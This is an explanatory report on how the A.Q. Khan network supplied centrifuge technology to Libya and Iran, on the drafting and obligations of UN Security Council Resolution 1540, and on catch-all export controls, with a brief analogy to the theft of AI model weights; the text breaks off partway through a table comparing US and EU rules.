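# UN Security Council Resolution 1540 and the Proliferation Security Initiative: controlling private nuclear networks, and what carries over to AI model weights

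## How the Khan network supplied nuclear technology and which rules it avoided

United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540 and the Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI) are international measures against proliferation, the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and of the means to make them. The resolution, adopted in April 2004, requires every UN member to make private trafficking in these weapons a crime and to control the goods and technology used to make them. The PSI, launched by the United States in May 2003, is a voluntary arrangement among states that agree to stop suspect shipments. Both mainly target companies, brokers and shippers, which older treaties barely covered.

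The supply network of Abdul Qadeer Khan, the metallurgist who built Pakistan's uranium enrichment programme and then sold the technology abroad, exposed this gap. Artificial intelligence now poses a related problem. Anyone who has a trained model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, can run it with enough computing hardware. A thief or middleman could carry the weights file across a border without any government taking part, which is why the nuclear controls are worth examining as a precedent.

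### What the network sold, and to whom

Khan started as a buyer. In the 1970s he took centrifuge designs from Europe and recruited European suppliers for Pakistan's own bomb programme. *Unraveling the A. Q. Khan and Future Proliferation Networks*, by the analysts Albright and Hinderstein, describes how the contacts who had imported for Pakistan gradually began exporting for profit. Albright and Hinderstein think Khan also acted from pan-Islamic feeling and hostility to Western controls.

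The network's main product was the gas centrifuge, a cylinder that spins uranium hexafluoride gas so fast that the heavier uranium atoms move outwards, leaving the gas near the axis slightly richer in uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Each machine enriches the gas so little that an enrichment plant links thousands of them and passes the gas from stage to stage. Khan's associates sold two Pakistani models: the P1, with an aluminium rotor, and the P2, whose rotor of maraging steel (a very strong alloy) spins faster and enriches more.

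Iran became the network's first major customer in 1987, when it received centrifuge designs and samples. In the mid-1990s it bought about 500 P1 centrifuges, some of them discarded from Pakistan's own plant. Albright and Hinderstein estimate that in a year these could have made a quarter of the weapons-grade uranium needed for one bomb. The designs may have mattered more than the machines. In *AQ Khan Redux* (2023), a retrospective for the London defence institute RUSI, Daniel Salisbury counts at least ten centrifuge models that Iran has developed since. North Korea is believed to have received around two dozen centrifuges in about 2000, though the evidence for that sale is thin. Khan also made an offer to Iraq in 1990, but Iraqi officials suspected a sting.

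Libya sought the most from the Khan network. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear programmes, reconstructed Libya's dealings with the network in *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008). Khan first offered centrifuge technology to a Libyan official in January 1984, but Libya declined because it lacked the necessary people and industry. A deal in 1991 came to little after a UN embargo left much of the equipment in storage in Dubai. Libya returned to the network in 1995 and in 1997 received 20 assembled P1 centrifuges and parts for 200 more. It received two sample P2 centrifuges in September 2000, then ordered 5,000 of them and later raised the order to 10,000.

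In *The A.Q. Khan Illicit Nuclear Trade Network and Implications for Nonproliferation Efforts*, Albright and Hinderstein (2006) estimate that such a plant would have a capacity of roughly 50,000 separative work units a year, or about five per machine. Separative work units are the standard measure of enrichment effort. A kilogram of weapons-grade uranium takes about 200 units, so the plant could produce 250 kilograms a year, enough for more than ten weapons.

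The network also promised the rest of the plant, including pipework, uranium gas to feed it and a machine shop for making spare centrifuges. In late 2001 or early 2002 it supplied papers on how to build a nuclear bomb. The design appears to be that of a 1960s Chinese warhead weighing about 500 kilograms, and the drawings covered nearly all of it. Libya told the inspectors that it had not used the papers, and they found no sign that it had.

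It is debatable how close all this brought Libya to a weapon. Salisbury notes for RUSI that much of the equipment was barely unpacked, some of it was of poor quality, and the skill to use it proved hard to sell. But IAEA inspectors also found that much of the network's sensitive information, including weapon design, existed in electronic form. Of everything Khan sold, these files most resemble model weights. Governments can impound a centrifuge, but they cannot be sure they have seized every copy of a file. Albright and Hinderstein feared that the network's library of designs and manuals could become the core of a successor network.

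### One Libyan order, from drawing to ship

A P2 centrifuge has about a hundred different components, so 10,000 machines required about a million parts. The network had them made outside Pakistan, in roughly half a dozen main workshops, and the IAEA eventually listed 13 countries that components and equipment had come from. The best-documented part of the route carried aluminium parts from Malaysia, and the Malaysian police's *Press Release by Inspector General of Police* (2004) describes it almost invoice by invoice.

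That document needs some care because it relies on one suspect's account and clears a company that, according to the Mail & Guardian, the Malaysian prime minister's son co-owned. It is also wrong in places. For instance, the police described the uranium gas that Pakistan sent to Libya as enriched, but measurements in the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2004) showed natural uranium in one of the small cylinders and depleted uranium in the other. The document is probably more reliable on shipments and machinery, where the police had company records to work from.

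The suspect was Buhary Seyed Abu Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman in Dubai who had once sold air conditioning to Khan's laboratory and was now the network's broker. In 2001 he planned to have the parts made in Turkey, but he then took the work to Scomi Precision Engineering (SCOPE), whose factory in Shah Alam, Malaysia, had about 30 permanent staff. He described the order as oil and gas components bound for Dubai.

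The technical expertise came from Urs Tinner, a Swiss engineer whose father had dealt with Khan since the 1980s. Tahir placed him in the factory as a technical consultant from April 2002, and Tinner's father and brother helped procure the machine tools. Staff remembered that Tinner took back each drawing once a part was finished and erased the copies on the factory's computer, saying this protected trade secrets. When he left in October 2003, he took the hard disk and his own personnel file. The factory could therefore make the parts without ever holding a design that would have revealed their purpose.

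SCOPE bought 300 tonnes of aluminium bars and tubes from the Singapore subsidiary of a German firm. The purchase needed no licence because those grades of aluminium were not controlled. Between December 2002 and August 2003, the factory sent four consignments, together worth about 13 million ringgit, to a trading company in Dubai. An earlier packing list names a different Dubai firm as the recipient, but those goods went to a third firm on Tinner's instructions. The Malaysian police found no documents at SCOPE that mentioned Libya.

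The Khan network sent parts through Dubai so that they would be hard to trace any further. According to Albright and Hinderstein, a workshop usually shipped its parts there under a false end-user certificate (the document in which a buyer declares who will use the goods and for what), and the network then repackaged them and sent them on. Dubai's free-trade zone suited transshipment, the transfer of cargo between vessels in an intermediate country, because officials there checked little of what passed through. Most of the items that inspectors later found in Libya had come through Dubai, some more than once.

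The repackaging was not always thorough. When Tahir loaded five containers onto the BBC China, a German-owned freighter bound for Libya, the wooden boxes inside still carried SCOPE's logo. US officials quoted in HeraldNet's *Parts interception may have forced Libya's hand* said that the ship's manifest did not list the cargo. American and European authorities had the ship diverted in the Mediterranean to the Italian port of Taranto. The police inventory lists about 25,400 aluminium parts of nine kinds, none of them rotating parts.

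Other workshops worked on the rest of the order. Turkish firms imported subcomponents from Europe and assembled motors, power supplies and ring magnets. The South African contribution was larger. The Los Angeles Times' *New Branch Found in Nuclear Network* traces it to a dinner in Dubai in late 1999, where Tahir asked Gerhard Wisser, a German engineer settled in South Africa, to find someone who could build "certain pipe work systems", supposedly for a refinery. Wisser's commission was a million dollars. He brought in Johan Meyer, an old acquaintance from South Africa's former nuclear programme. Meyer's company, Tradefin, spent three years working on a two-storey steel structure for feeding uranium gas into 1,000 centrifuges and removing it.

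Meyer later admitted that he knew the system was for a nuclear plant, though his lawyer said he was never told where the plant would be. He built it in an open part of the factory, where visitors could see it. Police found it there in September 2004, dismantled and packed in 11 freight containers.

No one in the network managed to make the rotors. The network sent Tradefin a special lathe for the job, but Meyer's lawyer said that the right steel was not available in South Africa. After some months the lathe went back to Dubai, and it later turned up in Libya. It is unclear from this account whether export controls contributed to the steel shortage. Libya never received the rotating parts of the P2, and without them it could not assemble a single complete machine from the thousands of components it had paid for.

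### The rules of the time

The central treaty is the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. Under it, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept IAEA inspections, and states that have them promise not to pass them on. Only governments make these promises. Ahlström writes in *United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540* that the treaties on weapons of mass destruction set out to prevent proliferation among states and, with the possible exception of the chemical weapons convention, could not deal with anyone else.

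The Malaysian police argued that the treaty covers nuclear material such as uranium and plutonium, but not centrifuge parts. This slightly understates the treaty's reach, since its third article requires inspections when a state exports equipment specially designed for making fissile material. But that duty also falls on the state, and the treaty does not specify how a government should police its own factories. Malaysia had not signed the Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement under which states report exports of specifically nuclear equipment to the IAEA, and its atomic energy act did not cover centrifuge parts. So SCOPE had broken no law, and neither, it seemed, had the broker, Tahir. Fox News' *confessed nuclear black marketeer freed* reported that the day after the police published their findings, their chief said Tahir had committed no crime in Malaysia and was free to leave.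 The government later detained him, but according to the Taipei Times (2008), it was preparing to release him by June 2008.

Malaysia had no export controls, which are laws that require a government licence to send certain goods, software or technology out of the country. Such laws usually rely on a published control list. The difficult items on any list are dual-use goods, which have both civilian and weapons uses. Even with a list, a customs officer would probably have struggled to identify the seized parts. Malaysian nuclear officials who looked at photographs of them could not say that they belonged to a centrifuge, and thought they would fit many industrial or household devices.

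Countries with more experience coordinated their lists through the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a limited group of exporting states that agree on voluntary guidelines. Malaysia was not a member, and few people had thought of it as a potential supplier of nuclear equipment. But Turkey and South Africa were members, so it is hard to blame the whole affair on the group's limited membership. Albright and Hinderstein argue that membership actually helped the smugglers, because firms in those two countries could buy from other members with almost no check on the final use. They call this one of the most embarrassing aspects of the scandal.

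South Africa already had the necessary laws. When Wisser pleaded guilty in September 2007, the court convicted him under statutes of 1993 and 1999, as the South African Council for the Non-Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction (2007) recorded. But the authorities had no reason to investigate until December 2003, when American officials passed on a lead about Tradefin after Libya had opened its programme to inspection. The police at first found only that a lathe had arrived and later left. Wisser's prison terms were all suspended, but he gave up 2.8 million euros and 6 million rand.

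In Europe, the problem was more with gaps in the control lists. Much of the equipment for Libya's machine shop came from or through Spain and Italy, and Albright and Hinderstein note that some of it was not on the dual-use list, though it was good enough for making centrifuges. Buyers who knew the control thresholds could order equipment just below them.

Resolution 1540 is directed at non-state actors, meaning people or entities acting without lawful authority from any state. Ahlström counts the Khan network among them. The description fits Tahir and Tinner reasonably well, but it is harder to apply to Khan, who ran a government laboratory, sold machines from the national programme and, according to Tahir, sent some of the goods to Libya by air directly from Pakistan. Khan insisted that he had acted alone, but many experts doubt it. If they are right, part of the trade had official cover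 that no rule about private suppliers would have removed.

### Timeline, 2003–2004

The dates suggest that both instruments were only partly a response to the Khan affair. American intelligence had penetrated the network to some extent by 2000, and the United States had proposed both instruments before the ship reached Taranto. The public scandal came later and added to the support for them.

- 31 May 2003: US President George W. Bush announces the PSI in Kraków, Poland.
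- 23 September 2003: Bush urges the Security Council, in a speech to the UN General Assembly, to adopt a resolution against proliferation.
- 4 October 2003: the BBC China puts in at Taranto, where the authorities remove five containers of centrifuge parts.
- 19 December 2003: Libya announces that it is giving up its nuclear weapons programme.
- 4 February 2004: Khan confesses on Pakistani television, and President Pervez Musharraf pardons him soon afterwards.
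- 28 April 2004: the Security Council adopts Resolution 1540.

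## How Resolution 1540 was adopted and what it obliges states to do

The Security Council's five permanent members (Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States) had been exchanging drafts of Resolution 1540 for about four months by the time of the February 2004 revelations about the Khan affair. Many accounts still name the affair as one of the resolution's two causes. The Stimson Center's *UNSCR 1540 at 20 Years* (2024) and the Fourth Freedom Forum's *Nuclear Non-Proliferation and the United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540* both pair it with the attacks of 11 September 2001, and the latter cites the February 2004 revelations.

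Some of the resolution's wording came from older texts. In the Center for International Trade & Security's *1540 Compass* (2014), Richard Cupitt, the US State Department's coordinator for the resolution, compared it with earlier documents and found the closest match in the Kananaskis Principles. The G8 group of large industrial states issued these principles in June 2002, more than a year before the BBC China put in at Taranto, to keep terrorists away from weapons of mass destruction. The resolution's drafters reused five of the six principles in whole or in part, and they copied the duty to "account for and secure" dangerous items almost word for word. Every permanent member of the Security Council except China had already agreed to the principles at the G8, so their diplomats could borrow from them safely.

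Fear of terrorism prompted most of these early steps. In September 2001 the Council adopted Resolution 1373, which obliged every state to act against terrorism and set up a committee to follow progress. The drafters of Resolution 1540 borrowed the idea of a committee and the concern with finance from it. India had steered two resolutions through the UN General Assembly on keeping weapons of mass destruction from terrorists. According to Datan's history of the drafting, *Security Council Resolution 1540* (2005), Britain circulated a paper within the European Union in early 2003 that suggested a "Counter-Proliferation Committee".

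Officials may still have had Khan's network in mind when they drafted rules for private suppliers, even though the public had not yet heard of it. By August 2003 Washington was apparently passing Pakistan information about Khan. Cupitt worked from open sources and warns that many of the relevant documents remain classified.

Khan's exposure did help the draft. On 11 February 2004, a week after Khan's televised confession, Bush described the network in a speech and urged the Council to pass the resolution quickly. When the Council debated the draft that April, the American and Russian delegates warned of black markets in weapons technology. Cupitt judges that the revelations, together with the Madrid bombings of March 2004, broadened support for a text whose main ideas already existed. That seems right, though there is little evidence that any particular state changed its mind because of Khan.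 Most Council members spoke chiefly about terrorists. The British delegate cited Osama bin Laden, the sarin attack in Tokyo and the anthrax attacks of 2001, but did not mention Khan.

### From first draft to vote

The United States and Britain discussed the earliest drafts of the resolution between themselves, according to *Terrorism and Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst, 2004), a briefing for the London institute Chatham House. The two countries then brought in the other permanent members of the Security Council, and Russia contributed its own draft.

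Datan compared the drafts of 16 and 19 December 2003 and found that the drafters had made the text stricter in those three days. They had told states to enforce their controls as well as adopt them, and had extended the controls to equipment and technology as well as materials. They had also placed two paragraphs under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which allows the Council to impose sanctions or authorise force. By January, Chapter VII covered all the operative paragraphs, the numbered ones that set out what the Council decides or asks.

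The permanent members seem to have argued most fiercely over interdiction, the stopping or seizing of a shipment on its way, which was the central idea of the PSI. The December drafts called on states to cooperate "to prevent, and if necessary interdict, shipments" that would contribute to proliferation. Datan writes that China was the last permanent member to accept the draft, and did so only after the word "interdict" was removed. The word was still in the draft in February but was gone by 24 March. China's ambassador later confirmed in open session that the drafters had deleted "a reference to interdiction" at China's request. The wording that Datan quotes does not name the PSI, although some accounts describe the deletion as removing the PSI from the text.

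It is hard to tell how much the United States lost by this. Ahlström writes that Washington wanted a binding authorisation to seize weapons in transit, because the law of the sea gave it too little power to seize them. Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst also describe early drafts as authorising forcible interdiction. Yet the December paragraph only called upon states to act, and only as far as national and international law already allowed. That wording would probably have given a navy political cover but no new right to board a ship. The final text calls for "cooperative action to prevent illicit trafficking", again within existing law.

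The 1540 Committee, which monitors the resolution and is made up of all 15 Council members, was a late addition. In drafts until March, states would have reported to the Council's president or to the UN Secretary-General. The United States resisted a committee until about two weeks before the vote.

On 24 March the permanent members officially gave the draft to the Council's ten elected members. Campaign groups had already obtained copies and were demanding a public debate, and six governments, including those of Canada and South Africa, asked for one too. The Council normally discusses drafts in private, but it held a public debate on 22 April. More than a quarter of the UN's members asked to speak, according to the record of the UN Security Council's *4950th meeting* (2004).

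States other than the sponsors won some changes. Germany and many others wanted the text to mention disarmament because they believed the surest way to keep weapons from terrorists was to have fewer of them. The sponsors added two references to disarmament in the preamble, which imposes no duties. They also extended the committee's term from six months to two years. Brazil had less success. It circulated an alternative approach and then a set of amendments, and complained that the sponsors had taken up only a few of them. Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst conclude that the open meeting led to very few amendments and that the real negotiation took place in private.

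Pakistan, then an elected member of the Council, changed its position the most. On 22 April its ambassador, Munir Akram, said he saw no justification for adopting the resolution under Chapter VII. Six days later Pakistan voted for it, and Akram thanked the sponsors for revising the draft three times. They had made clear that states need not join treaties against their will. They had also added the word "henceforth" to the preamble, which Cupitt takes as confirmation that the resolution does not apply to past conduct. This mattered to Pakistan's government, which had just pardoned Khan. The sponsors also had a reason to compromise. The Arms Control Association reported that American officials wanted the vote before May, when Pakistan would take over the Council's presidency.

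The vote on 28 April was unanimous. According to the record of the open debate, the United States, Britain and Russia had initiated the draft, Spain and Romania had joined as sponsors, and France said it would do the same. China had helped negotiate the text but referred to "the sponsors" as other states.

### What the paragraphs require

Under Article 25 of the UN Charter, members agree to carry out the Security Council's decisions. Whether a paragraph of the Council's *Resolution 1540* (2004) is binding therefore depends on its opening verb. States must do what the Council "decides" they shall do, but they may decline what it "calls upon" or "invites" them to do.

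| Paragraph | Verb | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Decides | States shall give no support to non-state actors that seek nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or the means to deliver them |
| 2 | Decides | States shall adopt and enforce laws that forbid non-state actors to make, acquire, possess, develop, transport, transfer or use such weapons, or to attempt, assist or finance any of this |
| 3 | Decides | States shall set up domestic controls, including controls over related materials |
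| 4 | Decides, then calls upon | The Council creates a committee for up to two years and asks states to report to it within six months |
| 5 | Decides | The resolution leaves rights and duties under the three main weapons treaties unchanged |
| 6 | Calls upon | States should draw up control lists where necessary |
| 7 | Invites | States that are able to help should assist those that ask |
| 8 | Calls upon | States should support the treaties and inform industry and the public of their duties |
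| 9 and 10 | Calls upon | States should pursue dialogue and cooperate against trafficking |
| 11 | Expresses its intention | The Council will monitor progress and may take further decisions |

The binding paragraphs are grouped at the front because Pakistan asked the drafters to put them there. Paragraph 4 is the exception, because it creates the committee by decision but only asks states for reports. Reporting is therefore not an obligation under the text, although *UN Security Council Resolution 1540*, a summary by the campaign group Reaching Critical Will, describes it as one. India had complained in the debate that earlier resolutions on terrorism produced a great deal of reporting and few results.

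Paragraphs 1 and 2 deal with finished weapons and their means of delivery. Most of what the Khan network sold counts instead as "related materials", a definition that, according to Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst, matters only for paragraph 3. Ahlström reads paragraph 1 more broadly and thinks that "any form of support" must include goods and technology. But paragraph 1 bars only support to non-state actors, and the network's customers were governments. Paragraph 2 requires states to ban assisting non-state actors to make weapons, but it is uncertain whether that ban would cover a broker who helps a government make one.

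Most of the practical obligations are therefore in paragraph 3, which has four parts. Under 3(a), states must account for sensitive items and secure them in production, use, storage and transport. Under 3(b), they must protect them physically. These duties apply where leaks begin, such as at the Pakistani plant whose discarded centrifuges went to Iran. In their briefing, Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst cite the apparent theft of computer discs from the American nuclear laboratory at Los Alamos in 2004 as a sign that rich countries also needed to do more.

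Under 3(c), states must run border controls and police work that can detect and stop illicit trafficking and brokering, which was Tahir's role in the Khan network. Paragraph 3(d) requires controls on exports, transit, trans-shipment and re-exports. States must also control the financing and transport of this trade, check end users, and set criminal or civil penalties for violations. After April 2004, Malaysia therefore had to introduce export controls, and Dubai's free-trade zone needed stricter ones.

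South Africa's delegate questioned how much licensing could achieve. He pointed out that no one applies for permission to export to a known terrorist group. The application will name a front company, and officials can refuse it only if someone has told them who the real buyer is. The Khan case supports his point, since South African authorities learned of Tradefin's steelwork from an American tip. But the resolution does not oblige states to share intelligence. Paragraph 3(c) mentions international cooperation "when necessary", and paragraph 10 only calls for it.

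The resolution also does not fully specify what states must control. It defines related materials as materials, equipment and technology that are covered by treaties or "arrangements", or included on national lists, and that could be used for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. It does not name the arrangements, though the drafters evidently meant groups such as the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Pakistan told the Council that the lists of these closed groups could not be imposed on non-members. Peru and South Africa wanted one specific list, partly because hospitals, universities and veterinary clinics also handle dual-use materials and need to know which rules apply. The Council did not supply one, and in paragraph 6 it only encouraged states to write their own.

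The definition excludes items that are not on any list. The Kananaskis Principles had covered such items with a catch-all rule, which requires exporters to get a licence even for unlisted goods that might be used in a weapons programme. Cupitt notes that the drafters left this rule out, which he takes as a sign of how divisive the issue was. The Khan network had relied on unlisted goods, including SCOPE's aluminium and some of the machine tools for Libya. A state could have complied with every binding paragraph of Resolution 1540 and still let these goods through.

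The definition of "means of delivery" is narrow too. It covers only missiles, rockets and other unmanned systems "specially designed" to carry the weapons. Earlier drafts had said "intended", which would have covered an ordinary drone if someone meant to use it to carry such a weapon. The sponsors dropped that wording to avoid hampering legitimate trade. Ahlström points out that, apart from nuclear missiles, few existing systems meet the definition.

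The phrase "appropriate effective" occurs five times in paragraphs 2 and 3, but the resolution gives no criteria for either word. Lawyers can often use published negotiating records to interpret an unclear treaty, but the Council published none for its closed talks. Each state can therefore judge for itself, at least at first, whether its laws are good enough. Many states also lacked the money and staff to do much to comply. Paragraph 7 invites richer states to help on request, and the G8 said it was prepared to do so.

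### Applying the definition to Khan

A footnote to the resolution defines non-state actors as those "not acting under the lawful authority of any State". Motive is irrelevant, so profit-seeking traders count as well as terrorists. An ordinary company also counts if it transports chemical weapons without its government's permission. The test is whether the actor had lawful authority for the particular act, so Khan's position as head of a state laboratory does not settle whether he was a non-state actor.

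If Khan sold the centrifuges on his own account, as he maintained, he would be a non-state actor despite his official position, because nobody had authorised the sales. If the resolution had been in force, Pakistan would have had to outlaw this kind of trafficking and enforce the law against him.

If Pakistan's government had formally approved the sales, the seller would fall outside the resolution's definition of a non-State actor, and paragraphs 1 and 2 would not apply to him. The Non-Proliferation Treaty would not have restrained him either, since Pakistan never joined it.

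Many suspect something between the two, in which powerful officials knew of the trade and let it continue but had no legal power to approve it. The word "lawful" suggests that Khan would still be a non-state actor in that case. But the footnote does not specify whose law counts or who decides, and Pakistan would hold the best evidence of what its officials had allowed. For this reason, Datan doubts that the provision could have applied to Khan. She thinks the trade was closely tied to the state and that lines of authority were deliberately blurred so that the government could deny involvement.

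The word "any" also leaves unclear whether an agent buying abroad for a government is a non-state actor. An agent whom Libya had sent to buy parts could argue that he was not one, because he was acting under Libya's authority, even though he was buying in another country. His opponents would reply that Libya had promised under the Non-Proliferation Treaty not to acquire nuclear weapons, so its authority for such purchases could not be lawful.

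Delegates knew the definition was sensitive. In the open debate, Akram said that non-state actors had often been instruments of states that wanted such weapons, and that Pakistan had recently dismantled one such network, which involved its own nationals. On this account, the customers and the smugglers were to blame. India's delegate replied, without naming Pakistan, that states could not escape accountability by saying that proliferation was the work of "private enterprise". South Africa objected that the draft ignored proliferation by states.

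Paragraph 3 closes part of the gap. As Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst stress, its controls apply to everyone who handles the items, including the state's own bodies. Pakistan must therefore guard and account for the equipment in its laboratories, whoever runs them. If a director flew centrifuges abroad today, it would expose a Pakistani breach of 3(a) or 3(d), even if nobody could establish whether he counted as a non-state actor. The paragraph is less useful against a government that wants the sale to go ahead, because that government would in effect be licensing itself, and the resolution does not spell out when it must refuse.

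### Whether the Council may legislate

Before 2001 the Council had used Chapter VII for particular crises, such as Iraq's invasion of Kuwait. Resolution 1373 was the first to set general rules for all states with no end date, and Resolution 1540 was the second. With Resolution 1540, the Council's 15 members imposed duties on all 191 UN member states without the consent that a treaty would need from each of them.

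Akram set out the objection most fully. He questioned whether the Council had the right to prescribe laws to sovereign parliaments, and argued that states should improve the treaties by negotiating as equals. He thought a body in which five nuclear powers hold vetoes was a poor choice to oversee non-proliferation. He also denied that the danger of weapons in private hands was imminent enough to be a threat to the peace under the Charter. India feared that the Council would upset the balance between itself and the General Assembly, and India's delegate asked who would "monitor the monitors". According to Ahlström, most of the delegations that spoke supported the draft's aim, but most also had reservations about the procedure.

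India and Pakistan had more at stake than most states because they were nuclear powers outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. New Zealand had its own doubts about the process but saw an advantage in restraining states that had chosen to stay outside the treaty. India and Pakistan were not alone in objecting. Algeria said the Charter gave the Council no mandate to legislate, but it supported the resolution and thought the urgency of the threat justified an exception.

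The legal case for the resolution starts with Article 39 of the Charter, which leaves the Council to determine whether a threat to the peace exists. The article does not define such a threat or require it to be imminent. The Council had already described the spread of these weapons as a threat in January 1992, and it did so again in the first line of Resolution 1540. Article 41 allows the Council to choose measures short of armed force. It gives examples, such as cutting economic relations, but Ahlström does not read them as a complete list. Article 25 makes the Council's decision binding, and under Article 103 the decision overrides other treaties. The drafters chose not to override the main weapons treaties, which paragraph 5 of the resolution leaves intact.

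Some international lawyers answer that Chapter VII covers only specific threats, and that a general worry about terrorists and smugglers is too abstract. Ahlström replies that this limit comes from the Council's past practice, not from the words of Article 39. He also cites the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, which upheld a broad reading of the Council's powers. That ruling gives him less support than it seems to, because the Council had created the tribunal under Chapter VII and the judges were ruling on their own legitimacy.

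Articles 11 and 26 of the Charter are more awkward for the resolution's defenders because they give the UN only an advisory role in regulating armaments in general. The International Court of Justice has also held that states are bound only by arms limits they have accepted. Resolution 1540 does not cap any state's arsenal, which probably weakens this objection without refuting it. Ahlström cautiously concludes that nothing in the Charter makes the resolution manifestly unlawful.

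The sponsors disagreed about whether the Council was legislating. Spain's delegate said it was, for the whole international community. France's delegate said the Council was only setting goals, and that each state would write its own rules and penalties. The French position helps explain why the duties are so vague, since more detailed duties would have made it harder to deny that the Council was making law.

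Sponsors also argued that a treaty would take too long. The General Assembly's convention on nuclear terrorism, which had been stalled in negotiation for years, was one example. The Assembly adopted it in April 2005, after seven years of talks and almost a year after Resolution 1540. The treaty route was slow, but it did produce a text that states could accept or refuse.

Much of the alarm about Chapter VII came from fear that the resolution would be used to justify force. A year earlier, the American and British governments had justified invading Iraq by their reading of past Council resolutions. Pakistan worried that a phrase about combating threats "by all means" might be used in the same way. Algeria and Brazil suggested either leaving Chapter VII out, since Article 25 was enough to make the duties binding, or confining it to the first three paragraphs. The sponsors kept it for the whole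 text, but Britain assured the Council that any enforcement would need a new decision, and the American delegate said that the draft was "not about enforcement". Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst confirm that the resolution lacks the language the Council normally uses to authorise force.

On the day of the vote, Akram repeated that the Council "cannot legislate for the world", then voted in favour. Pakistan's Mission to the UN published his statement as *Security Council Resolution on Non-Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction*. It is disputed whether any court can review such a decision. Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst conclude that states must treat it as valid unless the International Court of Justice takes up a case and rules otherwise. Ahlström argues that if governments pass the laws the Council demanded, they will in effect have accepted its authority to demand them.

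## Catch-all export rules and controls on technology sent electronically

Governments that wrote export laws to comply with Resolution 1540 had to decide for themselves how to treat goods that were not on any control list. The Khan network had bought many such goods, including some for Libya.

### What a control list misses

Control lists define many items by measurable properties. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's dual-use list, for example, covers aluminium alloy tubes and cylinders that are more than 75 millimetres across and can reach a tensile strength of 460 megapascals. The strength matters because a centrifuge rotor has to withstand very fast spinning. Weaker alloys fall outside the list, whatever the quantity ordered.

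Most of the aluminium that went to SCOPE, the Malaysian factory that machined parts for Libya, seems to have been the weaker kind. The Malaysian police identified it as grades 6061 and 6082, which usually break at a little over 300 megapascals. The Institute for Science and International Security's *A Selection of Internal Bikar Metal Asia Invoices, Delivery Notices, and Facsimiles* (2010) includes a delivery note from the supplier in Singapore for a tube 212 millimetres wide and 2.3 metres long, which SCOPE made into two outer casings for P2 centrifuges. The casing stands still while the rotor spins inside it, so it does not need the strongest metal.

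These papers also complicate the police account. A June 2002 invoice addressed to Urs Tinner at SCOPE includes tubes of a much stronger alloy for P1 centrifuge rotors. That alloy is on dual-use lists, and according to the Institute for Science and International Security, a company near SCOPE made rotor tubes from it. A control list could therefore have covered part of the order, but Singapore's law on strategic goods took effect only in January 2003.

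The Nuclear Suppliers Group also has a list of specifically nuclear equipment, which includes finished parts such as centrifuge casings and molecular pumps. The police counted 2,208 of each on the BBC China. But the list covers these parts only if they are "especially designed or prepared" for enrichment, and an official must recognise the design to apply that test. Malaysia's own nuclear experts could not recognise it from photographs.

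SCOPE said it had not recognised the design either. Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, reported that the company admitted making the parts but said it did not know their final destination. A spokeswoman told Energy News Bulletin that SCOPE had acted "in good faith" and had no reason to suspect another purpose, because oil and gas machinery uses thousands of aluminium and steel components. She added that its engineers lacked the expertise to know what the parts were for. The Taipei Times quoted another representative as saying that up to 30 other Malaysian firms could have made them.

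Malaysiakini's *Secretive Swiss consultant kept Scope in the dark* reported that the police accepted SCOPE's claim of ignorance, cleared the company, and found that the broker Tahir knew the real purpose. SCOPE had an obvious interest in making that claim, but it is plausible because Tinner had taken steps to keep the staff from learning more.

### The three triggers

Under a catch-all rule, whether an export needs a licence depends on its end use or end user. In the talk *"Catch All" Controls*, Nilsson (2000), a US Commerce Department official, calls this the basic principle of the American system. An exporter may need a licence for an unlisted item if it knows that the item will serve a weapons programme, if it suspects so, or if the government has informed it of the risk. SCOPE's order for ordinary aluminium tubes can serve as a test case if we assume that the supplier was subject to a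 law with all three triggers.

**The exporter knows.** If Tinner had told the supplier that the tubes were for Libyan centrifuges, the supplier would have needed a licence. Smugglers rarely disclose this, and a rule that required certain knowledge would give firms a reason not to ask. American law therefore also counts awareness of a high probability as knowledge, and a court can infer that awareness if someone deliberately avoided learning the facts.

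When a catch-all rule depends on the exporter's suspicion, the supplier has to notice warning signs, which American guidance calls red flags. Nilsson's example is a small bakery that orders a high-performance computer. SCOPE's order was less strange. The 300 tonnes of aluminium were a lot for such a small factory, but its business was precision engineering. In early 2002 it sent the supplier 15 drawings to show defects in the tubes, which is also normal for a careful customer. A metal dealer probably would not have seen enough to suspect anything.

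The factory's staff had more reason to be suspicious, because Tinner had taken back his drawings and redirected a consignment. A suspicion rule would probably have required SCOPE to ask questions before shipping the parts, although the staff had already accepted his explanation about trade secrets.

**The government informs the exporter.** Officials write to the supplier to say that the order needs a licence. The supplier does not have to understand centrifuges, and it cannot claim afterwards that it did not know. But officials first have to know about the order. American intelligence had partly penetrated the network by 2000, yet the CIA and MI6 did not approach the Malaysian police until 10 November 2003, five weeks after the search of the BBC China.

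An earlier letter might have stopped the aluminium, but it might also have alerted the network that someone was watching. According to some reports, Tinner was working for the CIA as early as 2000 or 2001, though Swiss prosecutors date his formal relationship with the agency to 2003. Intelligence services with a source inside a network may prefer to let an order go ahead.

The American notices began because exporters complained that they did not know which customers worried the government. Officials from several agencies then started reviewing proposed exports and issuing warnings. According to Nilsson, the Commerce Department can either write to a company privately or publish a customer's name and the restrictions on it in the Federal Register, the government's daily record of new rules. Publication reaches every exporter, but it also alerts the customer, who may then buy under another name.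 A private letter avoids that, but the customer can still try a competitor who has not received one.

A notice does not necessarily ban the sale. If the exporter applies for a licence, the Commerce Department consults other departments, usually Defense, Energy and State. They consider whether the item suits its stated purpose, how much it could add to a weapons programme and how likely the buyer is to divert it.

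### How the American and European rules differ

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, administers the American rules. Its nuclear rule is in the eCFR, the official online code of federal regulations. The European Union's catch-all is in Article 4 of *Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2021).

| | US nuclear end-use rule | EU regulation |
|---|---|---|
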